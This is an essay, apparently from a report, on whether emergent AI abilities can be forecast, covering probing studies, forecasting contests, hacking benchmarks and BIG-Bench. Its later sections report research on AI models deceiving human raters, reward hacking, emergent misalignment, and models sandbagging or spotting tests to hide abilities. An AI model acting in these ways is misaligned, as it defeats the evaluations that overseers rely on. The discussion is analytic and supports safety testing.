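Induction heads are unusual because researchers know what has to form first. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (Naidu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) looked for similar precursors in ten tasks with known algorithms, such as adding binary numbers and searching a network of connected points. On six of the tasks, the loss barely changed over a large range of training compute and then dropped steeply.

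Linear probes were trained to recover the intermediate results that a standard algorithm would use, such as the carry from one column to the next. The carry could be recovered from the network's internal activity while the loss was still flat. In a fully trained network that added 16-bit numbers, erasing the carry raised the loss from less than a billionth to about 0.03, while erasing a random direction made almost no difference.

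Like Nanda's progress measures for grokking, these probes require knowing the algorithm first. The intermediate results also did not always appear in the order the algorithm uses them, so a forecaster who finds one can't tell how many are still missing.

### How much depends on the random seed

Some uncertainty remains even if a forecaster understands the task well. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained many transformers of each size on addition and tested them on longer sums than those in the training data. At many sizes, the scores fell into a high and a low cluster, and the random seed determined which cluster a network's score fell into. By choosing among the seeds, the researchers could make scores from the same experiments either rise smoothly with model size or jump suddenly.

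Suppose that small, medium and large networks succeed with probabilities of 20, 50 and 80 per cent, and a laboratory trains one of each. There is a 32 per cent chance that only the large one succeeds, so that the ability appears suddenly at the large size, and an equal chance that only the small one fails, so that it appears suddenly at the medium size. There is also a 20 per cent chance that a network fails even though a smaller one succeeds. If the laboratory trained a hundred networks of each size, it would see the success rate rise gradually with size.

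Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found similar randomness in Pythia language models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each. On a simple task of continuing a repeated sequence, some of the smaller models never succeeded, while all ten succeeded at 160 and at 410 million parameters. Larger models also tended to learn the task earlier in training. In any one model, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then jumped between two saved copies.

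The researchers traced the jump to sparse attention patterns, in which an attention head concentrates on a few relevant tokens and ignores the rest. Before the jump, the important heads spread their attention almost evenly. To test whether this mattered, the researchers took a copy of the model saved just before the jump and replaced the attention patterns in 16 heads with those from a copy saved just after it. This recovered most of the missing performance with the rest of the model unchanged, so the earlier copy already had most of what it needed apart from the right attention patterns.

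Experiments on artificial tasks suggest why finding the right pattern takes luck. In one, each output depended on three of 16 earlier positions. A network's loss stayed flat for long periods and fell abruptly each time the network found the right positions for another output. When the researchers nudged attention towards the right positions, the network learned the task smoothly and almost immediately. Longer inputs made the right positions much harder to find. Baherwani and colleagues think larger models learn earlier partly because they have more attention heads, each of which can search separately.

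Baherwani's group found that model size affects timing, which seems to conflict with Aoyama's formula, in which size made no detectable difference. But Aoyama's group looked for induction heads, while Baherwani's looked for the right answer to a particular prompt. Baherwani's smallest models were also below Aoyama's size range.

The patching experiment isn't a forecast, because it needs the attention patterns from the later copy. It also covers only simple tasks and models with fewer than a billion parameters. Still, chance may be less of an obstacle than it seems. Before a run starts, a forecaster can estimate the probability of success by training many small networks. During the run, a signal like Howe's can show how that seed is doing.

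### What a forecaster has to know beforehand

The main methods need different information, and none of them works from the model alone:

| Method | What the forecaster needs | Longest successful forecast |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pass rates | A test, and small models trained in the same way that sometimes pass it | 1,000 times the compute |
| Ruan and colleagues | A test, with scores from dozens of models on it and on standard tests | From models at or below Llama 2 7B's compute to Llama 3.1 405B |
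| Snell and colleagues | A test, labelled examples for fine-tuning, and small models from the same series | 4.3 times the compute |
| Howe | The circuit that forms first, and runs in which the ability cannot appear | About the last sixth of the time before the ability arrives |

All four depend on the training method, even where the table doesn't list it. Snell's group warns that its formula may not hold for models with a different design or training method, which would include reasoning models such as o1.

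Researchers know even less about the mechanism. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, note that for most of the 137 abilities Wei and colleagues listed, nobody has tested whether a compact internal mechanism explains them. Howe also points out that a leading laboratory trains one very large model at a time and has no matching runs in which the ability was blocked, so it can't measure how often it would raise a false alarm.

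No method yet identifies abilities that nobody has thought to test. In his grokking runs, Howe tried a more general signal that could be measured without the right answers. At first it seemed to give 34,200 steps' warning, but in a confirmation test it raised false alarms and mostly detected his changes to the training.

For now, people have to think of the abilities themselves. The Inverse Scaling Prize gathered ideas by paying outsiders to write tests that developers might not have considered. But entrants had to show a trend on existing GPT-3 models, so the contest could not reward anyone for naming an ability that no model yet had.

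## How have people's recorded forecasts compared with what happened?

People also forecast AI progress by judgement, and since 2021 several groups have recorded such forecasts and later checked them. These records are the only direct evidence of what was unpredicted, but they can't show that a result was unpredictable. A forecaster may have missed a published paper, spent only ten minutes on the question, or lacked information that a laboratory already had, so we also need to know why the forecasts failed.

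### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021, five months before Steinhardt published his argument from past surprises, his research group started a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. Forecasters predicted the best score that any AI system would have on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. MATH has competition mathematics problems that need a written answer, and MMLU is the multiple-choice exam on which DeepMind tested Gopher. The other two tested video recognition and the classification of photographs altered to fool the network. Between 60 and 70 people took part, with a prize pool of $5,000 for each benchmark. They gave probability distributions, so Steinhardt could also check whether each result fell inside the range they had given 90 per cent probability.

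These were the forecasts and results for the first year, in per cent:

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7 | 50.3 |
| MMLU | 57.1 | 67.5 |
| Video recognition | 73.0 | 75.3 |
| Altered photographs | 70.4 | 66.6 |

The MATH and MMLU results were both above the forecasters' 90 per cent range. The best score on MATH was 6.9 per cent when the contest began, and forecasters expected it to reach about 52 per cent in 2025. Steinhardt had expected slower progress than that. Progress was slower than forecast only on the altered photographs, which worried him because they test robustness, a safety property.

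Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters were simply bad. The average payout was only about $20 per question, and Hypermind's software limited how wide a range people could enter. But he had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, for a forecast of MATH in 2026, made with software that had no such limit. Samotsvety gave only about a 25 per cent chance that the best score would be above 50.3 per cent by then. Steinhardt suspected that the typical machine-learning researcher would have done worse than the contestants, but he had no recorded forecasts to prove it. He relied on his own surprise and on a remark someone made when his group released MATH, that the dataset was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

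A reader of the forecasting results suggested that forecasters could have taken a warning from how few people had tried the MATH benchmark by 2021. The best score on LAMBADA, which tests predicting a passage's last word, had risen from 7.3 to 49 per cent within a year of its introduction. He thought a similar jump was possible on MATH and that forecasters should have given a score of 80 per cent more than a 5 per cent chance, though he admitted he was saying so in hindsight.

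Google published the MATH result, from its Minerva model, on the day the question closed. Minerva had trained on 26 billion tokens of mathematical text, wrote out its working, and chose its final answer by majority vote over many attempts. To forecast its score, people had to guess that a laboratory would combine these techniques and publish before the deadline. That differs from forecasting what a larger model will be able to do, so the missed forecast is weaker evidence about scale than it first appears.

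### The second year

In July 2022 Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for the following June, with his reasoning. The best scores were 69.6 per cent on MATH and 86.4 per cent on MMLU, both close to the middle of his distributions, at the 41st and 66th percentiles. Forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters again put MMLU far too low. Their median was 72.5 per cent when Steinhardt made his forecast, and he had written that this seemed too low because combining two existing methods would already give 74.2 per cent.

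Steinhardt also checked whether his reasoning had been right. He had expected MMLU to improve mainly through scale, and the record did come from GPT-4 without any special training for the test. On MATH, the record came from a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had fine-tuned on step-by-step solutions. He estimated that this fine-tuning contributed 8 of the 18 points gained, although OpenAI had meant it only to standardise the format. He had forgotten that new models train on more data as well as being larger, and that they can be worse in some respects. This version of GPT-4, for example, had seen far less mathematical text than Minerva. He advised forecasters to leave room for causes they have not thought of.

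Two questions are a small sample, but they suggest that forecasters can improve quickly once they have seen one surprise. How surprising a result is can also depend a lot on who has the information. One contestant commented that they had stayed out of the MMLU question because they already knew GPT-4's score, many months before the public did.

### Experts and superforecasters

A larger record comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute, a research organisation, held in 2022. It brought together 169 people, some of them experts in the subjects covered and others superforecasters, generalists with an unusually good record. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities they had assigned to what actually happened in AI:

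| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Events with a 9 per cent probability do happen, and these four are not independent, because better general models raise all the scores together. But all four errors are in the same direction. At least one also had a mundane cause. In the tournament's first stage, superforecasters gave a 95 per cent chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would be below 55 per cent. Steinhardt says this was because they missed Minerva, which came out around the time they were forecasting.

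The forecasters were too optimistic about carbon removal, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in both did no better than a simple program that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the many questions about slow-moving quantities or rare events that did not occur. Forecasters' accuracy had almost no correlation with how likely they thought long-term catastrophes were.

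The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, industry leaders and superforecasters every month. In late 2025 it asked about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult problems from programming contests. When the benchmark came out earlier that year, no model could solve any of the hard problems at the first attempt. The median expert forecast a best score of 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the institute's report, says recent results suggest that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress. The problems change over time, and later sets may be harder, but the best score on record can no longer be below 33 per cent.

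A comment under the institute's post makes the leap look smaller. The test had 15 problems. The four best earlier models had each solved only one, and three between them, while GPT-5.2 solved five. The median expert's forecast of 14 per cent corresponds to about two problems, so the error was about three problems. The experts were still wrong about the question they were asked, which concerned the best single model, but with so few problems, one result is weak evidence of how fast the underlying ability grew. The panel also disagreed widely, and a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60 per cent by 2030.

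### Forecasts that were too high

People who expect rapid progress sometimes expect too much of it. Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by AI Digest, a site that explains AI trends. Most were early in their careers, and half expected machines that could do every human task better and more cheaply by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, an analysis from a research organisation that tracks AI trends, compares their median forecasts with the results at the end of the year:

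| Question | At time of forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning engineering, human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
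| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Some of the starting scores in the table were already out of date, because OpenAI had announced a model called o3 that scored 24 per cent on FrontierMath and about 72 per cent on SWE-bench Verified. Many forecasters therefore had a better starting point than the table shows.

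The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high partly because people reasoned that scores climb quickly to their ceiling once they start rising. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, three of its staff also made their worst forecasts by expecting faster progress than came, one on SWE-bench Verified and two on RE-Bench. The project published *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. A reader estimated in a comment on its blog that progress on the scenario's numerical measures was roughly 65 per cent of the forecast pace. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) cites an analysis of 64 AI questions settled by July 2021, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters expected progress too soon.

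Forecasters do not always underestimate AI, but in the 2025 survey they underestimated its performance at hacking by 20 points. Epoch AI reports that some forecasters did not extend the existing trend, and that many expected laboratories to avoid publishing high scores that would attract scrutiny. The forecasters also gave only a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did that year.

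### A steady index and a leap in hacking

In 2026 the gap between general progress and hacking widened. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. According to Epoch AI, the best model's score has risen fairly steadily since 2024, by about 14 to 15 points a year, so extending that line would have forecast the index well.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures models' hacking ability by the length of the tasks they can complete. It estimates how long a human expert would need for each task, then finds the length at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Over a year, the first rate makes the tasks 2.8 times longer and the second nearly 6 times longer. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber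 capability advancing?* (2026) reports that the newer models Claude Mythos Preview, from Anthropic, and GPT-5.5, from OpenAI, substantially exceeded both trends.

It is hard to say how far the two models exceeded the earlier trends. The set had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the test was too easy to measure its limit. AISI says it is unclear whether the two models are an isolated break or part of a faster trend. It also says its fitted curve is not a prediction, so the results depart from a trend but don't contradict a forecast. The models also did well on a different kind of test. A later version of Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts, and a second simulation that no model had finished before in 3 of 10.

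Other tests suggest that the model improved most at writing exploits, the code an attacker uses to take advantage of a weakness after finding it in a program. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* gathers about fifteen hacking benchmarks and concludes that Mythos Preview was a major advance in writing exploits. Anthropic researchers Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) call it a "step-change" in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, and were most concerned that the model could combine several exploits into a complete attack. Anthropic has an interest in making its model sound remarkable, but AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* is consistent with their account, reporting continued improvement on single hacking puzzles and significant improvement on multi-step attacks.

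*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says that Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks and that its skill at them arose from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work. Anthropic claims only that it did not explicitly train the model for this. Writing exploits draws heavily on coding, so Anthropic could have expected some improvement. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of claims about language models, responded to the excitement about Mythos Preview by saying that it was close to the trend on Epoch's index.

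Marcus's point is compatible with AISI's results, and together they fit Ganguli's thesis that overall performance is predictable while specific abilities are not. Barak's point about tasks that require every step to be right may explain part of the leap. If a model gets each step of a 32-step attack right 90 per cent of the time, it completes about 3 per cent of attempts. At 98 per cent per step, it completes about 52 per cent. This is only an illustration, because real models can retry a failed step, but it suggests that forecasters should have tracked the success rate on single steps as well as the index.

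In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster reviews their own mid-January predictions for the year. By early March, the forecast of how long a software task models could complete half the time already looked too low. The forecaster had also predicted that AI would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal, and first judged this prediction wrong too, then found the case more ambiguous. Forecasts like this one, about what a model will achieve in the world, are harder to settle than forecasts of a test score.

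### Asking researchers before they see the result

Contests like these cover only quantities that somebody has thought to measure. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure code without telling the user, and the models then gave hostile answers to unrelated questions, for example that AI should enslave humans. Nobody had been tracking this behaviour, but the team found a way to record expectations about it. Before publishing, they showed other researchers a list of possible results, real and invented ones mixed together, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising.

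The respondents did not know which results were real, so hindsight could not make the outcome seem obvious to them. This makes the poll better evidence of surprise than anything people said after the paper came out. It is weaker evidence about how often such surprises occur, since a team is more likely to run a poll when its result has already surprised it. The poll shows that researchers failed to foresee how fine-tuning on one narrow task would affect a model's behavior on others, but it does not show that they failed to foresee an effect of scale, because the model's size was fixed.

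## Do past surprises justify expecting new ones, including dangerous ones?

Steinhardt's list of four past shifts can't show how often shifts happen, because he picked the cases for having broken a trend. To judge how likely the next model is to bring a shift, we need to know how many past chances there were for a shift and how many produced one. We also need a reason to think the new behaviour could be dangerous, since none of the four shifts was a failure of any kind.

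### Four cases chosen for being surprising

In *More Is Different in Other Domains*, an appendix to his post, Steinhardt himself calls extrapolating from four data points "pretty sketchy" and says it is hard to tell a trend from cherry-picked examples. His most vulnerable claim is that trends break more and more often, which rests on the gaps between 1995, 2015, 2020 and 2021. The 2015 shift covers several years of change across the whole field, while the 2020 and 2021 shifts each come from one or two papers. Dividing the 2010s as finely would add AlexNet in 2012, word vectors in 2013, neural translation in 2014, and BERT and double descent in 2018. The shifts from 2012 onwards would then come every year or two, with no clear sign of speeding up.

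To make up for the small sample, Steinhardt looks at how often an increase in scale brings something new in other sciences. A gecko can climb walls because its feet have tiny bristles, each made of many keratin molecules, and a much smaller structure would not grip. A large number of ants form a colony, while a few wander and starve. He considers biology the closest comparison because evolution and training both build complicated things out of simple parts. These examples changed his mind about as much as the four from machine learning did.

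Examples such as geckos and ants show that emergence is easy to find in nature, but they leave out the cases where adding more of something produced nothing new. Evolution also kept the useful large structures and discarded the others, so biology may make growth look more productive than it usually is.

### Sorting 210 tasks

BIG-Bench, the large collection of language tasks, allows a proper count. In an appendix to their 2022 paper, Wei and colleagues sorted all 210 tasks in their version by how scores changed as models grew. Their lists give these totals:

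| How scores changed with model size | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Improved smoothly | 58 | 28% |
| Stayed near chance, then rose well above it (emergent) | 67 | 32% |
| Stayed near chance for every model (flat) | 45 | 21% |
| Anything else | 40 | 19% |

The last row includes 27 tasks on which models beat chance but size made no clear difference, and five on which larger models did worse. At least three of those five are tests of social bias.

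Emergent tasks outnumber smooth ones, which supports Steinhardt. Of the 67 emergent tasks, 25 emerged with GPT-3 or LaMDA, and 42 emerged only with PaLM, Google's later and larger family of models. There were 87 tasks on which no model before PaLM had beaten chance, and PaLM beat chance on 48 per cent of them. A forecaster who knew that rate could have predicted that the next generation would do many tasks that no earlier model could, but not which ones. Wei and colleagues found no clear trend in which kinds of task were emergent. Analogies and social reasoning had some of the highest shares of emergent tasks, while arithmetic and mathematics had relatively low shares.

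The share of emergent tasks is probably too high to apply to abilities in general. In a 2023 footnote, Steinhardt warns that BIG-Bench's contributors had implicitly designed the tasks to fool smaller models, so more of them would start at chance level. Two of the paper's co-authors also sorted the tasks by judgement, because they thought any numerical rule for "near chance" would be just as subjective. PaLM came in only three sizes, each about eight times larger than the last, which is too few to tell a sudden rise from a steep one. Most of the jumps people have identified in BIG-Bench occur under all-or-nothing scores.

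It is also unclear what counts as one ability. Arithmetic appears in all four rows of the table. Five versions of simple arithmetic improved smoothly, "modified arithmetic" emerged, and "multistep arithmetic" stayed flat. A task called just "arithmetic" is in the last row because it emerged at only 1 billion parameters. Far fewer cases would count under the stricter definition of Krakauer and colleagues, because researchers have looked for new internal representations in very few BIG-Bench tasks.

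The list of flat tasks has turned out to be a useful forecast of where models would improve. Wei and colleagues called these tasks, which included writing programs and mathematical induction, prime candidates for future emergence. Four years later, Bengio and colleagues write that AI agents reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, and that leading systems have reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions. But some of this progress came from reinforcement learning and longer chains of reasoning, not from larger models alone.

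### Which shifts came from making models larger

Developers who are planning a larger model want to know what will happen if they train a similar design at greater scale. The past cases differ in how closely they match that situation:

| Change | What increased | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from data, around 1995 | Storage and collections of text | Researchers adopted new methods |
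| Deep networks, around 2015 | Computing power and data | Network designs and training methods |
| Few-shot learning, 2020 | Parameters and training data | The mix of languages in the text |
| Grokking, 2021 | Training steps | Nothing |
| Double descent, 2018–2019 | Parameters, training steps or data | Nothing |
| Reasoning models, 2024 | Reinforcement learning and answer length | The training signal |

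Of Steinhardt's four shifts, only few-shot learning is close to scaling up a familiar design. The shifts of 1995 and 2015 happened because cheap hardware made different methods practical. They are good evidence that researchers will find new methods as computing gets cheaper, but poor evidence about a larger version of an existing model. Grokking came from longer training alone, but under conditions that are rare in large language models.

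Even the GPT series doesn't isolate the effect of size. GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters as GPT-1 and ten times as much training data, according to Windows on Theory.

PaLM shows how much factors other than scale can matter. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, the PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while GPT-3 with 175 billion and LaMDA with 137 billion did not. PaLM was also trained with less computation than either. Wei and colleagues suggest that it had better training data, with more code and more languages than LaMDA's, and a design that splits numbers into digits. Nobody has tested these explanations one at a time, because retraining such models would cost too much. On one of the 14 tasks, answering questions in Persian, a model needed both PaLM's training text and 62 billion parameters.

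The size at which an ability appears can also fall once people know the ability exists. One group found that fine-tuning models to follow instructions made those with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse and helped only at 68 billion. Soon afterwards, another group got similar behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter model of a different design. The same could happen with a dangerous ability, so a rule that covers only the largest models would stop protecting people once developers learned to build the ability into smaller ones.

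### From new abilities to new failures

BIG-Bench gives reason to expect new abilities but little evidence about new dangers. Steinhardt considers such dangers in *ML Systems Will Have Weird Failure Modes*, using a thought experiment about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training only because misbehaving would lead its developers to change it. He writes that he usually starts out sceptical of such scenarios, and that thinking about emergence removes some but not all of his scepticism.

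Past surprises justify a partial change of mind. They undermine the argument that larger models won't fail in a certain way because current models don't, since larger models could do few-shot translation when smaller ones couldn't. But they give no more reason to expect deception than any other imaginable failure.

Steinhardt tried to give a reason in his 2023 post *Emergent Deception and Emergent Optimization*, which offers two rules for predicting what will emerge. His loss rule is that if an ability would help a model reduce its training loss, a future model will probably have it, even if current models show little sign of it. Arithmetic fits because some training text contains sums, and in-context learning fits because recognising what kind of text comes next makes that text easier to predict.

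Collobert's group reasoned similarly in 2011, so the loss rule isn't only a product of hindsight. But the rule doesn't specify when an ability will appear, and almost any skill that people write about would reduce the loss a little. Steinhardt notes that training might stall before a model learns the ability, or that the model might reduce its loss in other ways.

Steinhardt's competition rule is that complex strategies replace simple ones as models grow and train on more and better data. He uses it to explain chain-of-thought prompting, which the loss rule doesn't clearly predict. Suppose a model is right 20 per cent of the time when it answers immediately, and must get five steps right in a row when it writes out its reasoning. At 60 per cent accuracy per step, writing out the steps succeeds only 8 per cent of the time, so answering immediately is better. The success rate rises to 17 per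 cent at 70 per cent accuracy and 33 per cent at 80, so writing out the steps becomes the better strategy at about 72 per cent. Someone who measured single-step accuracy in small models could anticipate the change. Here people made the switch by writing different prompts, but a network can also switch internally, as when a grokking network replaces memorised answers with an algorithm.

### Why deception might appear suddenly

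Steinhardt applies these ideas to models that learn from human ratings. He defines deception without reference to intent. A model deceives if it fools or manipulates the person rating it instead of doing the task, because the deception earns an equal or better rating. He thinks mild deception already existed in 2023, when OpenAI's InstructGPT often began its answers by saying there was no single right answer, even when there was one. He expects worse deception as models get more data about their raters and hold longer conversations with them.

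Now suppose that raters give an honest answer 6 out of 7, a deceptive answer that they don't notice 6.5, and a deceptive answer that they catch 1. If p is the chance that the deception goes unnoticed, the average rating for deceiving is:

6.5 × p + 1 × (1 − p)

This is more than 6 only if p is above about 91 per cent. A model that could fool raters 90 per cent of the time would therefore learn to be honest, and one that could fool them 92 per cent of the time would learn to deceive. Steinhardt adds that the real change would be less abrupt because some questions make deception easier than others. Suppose the chance of fooling the rater varies evenly across questions, up to 20 points either side of the model's average:

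| Average chance of fooling the rater | Range across questions | Questions on which deception pays |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40–80% | 0% |
| 70% | 50–90% | 0% |
| 75% | 55–95% | 10% |
| 80% | 60–100% | 23% |

A developer who counted only deceptive answers would see none until the average reached about 71 per cent. Instructing models to fool raters and measuring how often they succeeded would let the developer watch the ability grow from the start. The calculation shows what a developer would have to measure to get a warning, but it depends on invented ratings, so it doesn't establish that deception will appear suddenly.

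The other ability that worries Steinhardt is optimisation, meaning choosing among many possible actions according to their long-term consequences. Text prediction rewards some of this, because people write with plans in mind and tell stories about people who make plans. He argues that optimisation would lead to more reward hacking, in which a system scores highly in a way its developers did not intend. The studies he cites differ on whether reward hacking grows abruptly. In one, agents began to hack their rewards as they became more capable, while in another the amount of hacking followed smooth scaling laws.

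In 2023, Jacob Steinhardt gave better than even odds that emergent deception and optimisation would both lead to reward hacking in future models. Bengio and colleagues report that models now exploit loopholes in evaluations more often, which fits his forecast. But the forecast wasn't very bold, since researchers had already seen reward hacking in simpler systems. Models have also changed in ways other than scale since 2023, so the increase may not be due to scale alone.

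### Is the argument only that prediction is hard?

The reader who complained that Steinhardt had no evidence for the philosophical approach also wrote that Steinhardt's 2022 post showed, at most, that predicting phase transitions is "inherently difficult". If that is all it shows, it supports warnings of deception no more than predictions that larger models will be harmless. Steinhardt replied that neither approach is inferior, which does not answer this point.

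Steinhardt's 2023 rules are a better answer because they give reasons to expect particular failures. His main conclusion that year was that people can predict emergent risks concretely in at least some cases. This changes the argument, because someone who can name deception and planning as likely dangers is claiming only that extending today's test scores won't reveal them, not that they are unpredictable.

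### Would gradual progress leave enough time?

Andrew Ng, the computer scientist who founded DeepLearning.AI, thinks people will see dangerous abilities coming. In *Why Science-Fiction Scenarios of AI's Emergent Behavior Are Likely to Remain Fictional*, a 2024 letter to readers, he describes how his five-year-old daughter persuaded her three-year-old brother to lie about where she was hiding during a game of hide-and-seek. Ng overheard her giggling instructions, and the boy was a very unconvincing actor. Ng expects AI to learn deception gradually, as children do.

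Ng relies partly on the mirage argument, but his historical examples make a separate point. AlphaGo's victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol surprised the public, he writes, although it followed many years of gradual improvement in Go programs. Many specialists saw GPT-3 as promising long before ChatGPT made it famous, because they had watched BERT, GPT and GPT-2 lead up to it. Ng is right that some advances surprised only people who weren't following the field. GPT-3's few-shot skill, for example, surprised people inside OpenAI less than people outside it.

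But specialists were surprised too, as the forecasts for the MATH benchmark show. Gradual progress serves as a warning only to people who are measuring the right thing. Even using the smoother loss curves, Wei and colleagues found no straightforward way to predict when scores on their emergent tasks would rise. For a developer without a usable warning sign, a gradual change has much the same practical effect as a sudden one.

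Steady improvement can also have abrupt consequences. On the question-answering test TriviaQA, GPT-3's scores rose predictably with size and eventually passed the record held by a system fine-tuned for the task. Wei and colleagues do not necessarily count this as an emergent ability, but they think results like it helped turn researchers towards general models. A model's skill at planning an attack could likewise improve steadily for years and matter little until it exceeded that of the people it was helping.

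Gradual change still has an advantage over sudden change, because developers who look for warning signs can find them. Ng's confidence depends on people continuing to monitor AI systems and to run red-teaming exercises, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. His letter is therefore a good argument for testing, but it gives little reason to assume that the problem will take care of itself.

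### Leaving a margin

If new abilities are likely and people can foresee some of them, developers can test for the dangerous ones and act before a model clearly has them. Some developers already treat uncertainty about a dangerous ability as reason enough for caution. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released new models in 2025 with additional safeguards after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

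How large a margin needs to be depends on how often a developer tests. Suppose a company wants to act before a model succeeds at some dangerous task in half its attempts, and pass rates follow a law like the one OpenAI used for GPT-4's programming scores. In the expected case, each tenfold increase in training compute lowers −ln(pass rate) by 35 per cent. In a faster case it lowers it by 60 per cent. The company would have to act at these pass rates to be sure of staying below half until the next test:

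| Increase in compute before the next test | Expected case | Faster case |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 34% | 18% |
| Twofold | 45% | 40% |

A company that tests once per tenfold increase in compute has to allow for a wide range of outcomes, and would have to act at 18 per cent to be safe in the faster case. If it tests each time compute doubles, including during a training run, it can wait until 40 per cent. Frequent tests therefore allow a smaller safety margin, and they matter more when the company is unsure how fast the ability will grow.

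If every model so far fails every attempt at a task, developers need an indirect measure, such as success on single steps or the results of fine-tuning a smaller model on the task. They also have to allow for techniques applied after a model's initial training, such as letting it use more computation when it answers. Bengio and colleagues report that gains increasingly come from these techniques, so a model that passes its safety tests can later become more capable without getting larger.

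The test results may also be misleading. Models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, and in some experiments they have performed below their ability when tested. In Steinhardt's deception example, a model could hide the skill that testers need to measure. Outside checks on the margin are also weak. Bengio and colleagues note that most risk-management initiatives are voluntary, although a few jurisdictions are starting to write some into law. They also note that there is no established way to check a developer's judgement that a risk is acceptable before it releases a model.

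A safety margin cannot protect against an ability that nobody has thought to test for. Open-ended red-teaming can find some of these abilities, because testers can follow up on whatever the model does. But a red team that finds nothing has not shown that the risk is low, since testers often miss software faults, especially when they have little time or limited access to the system.
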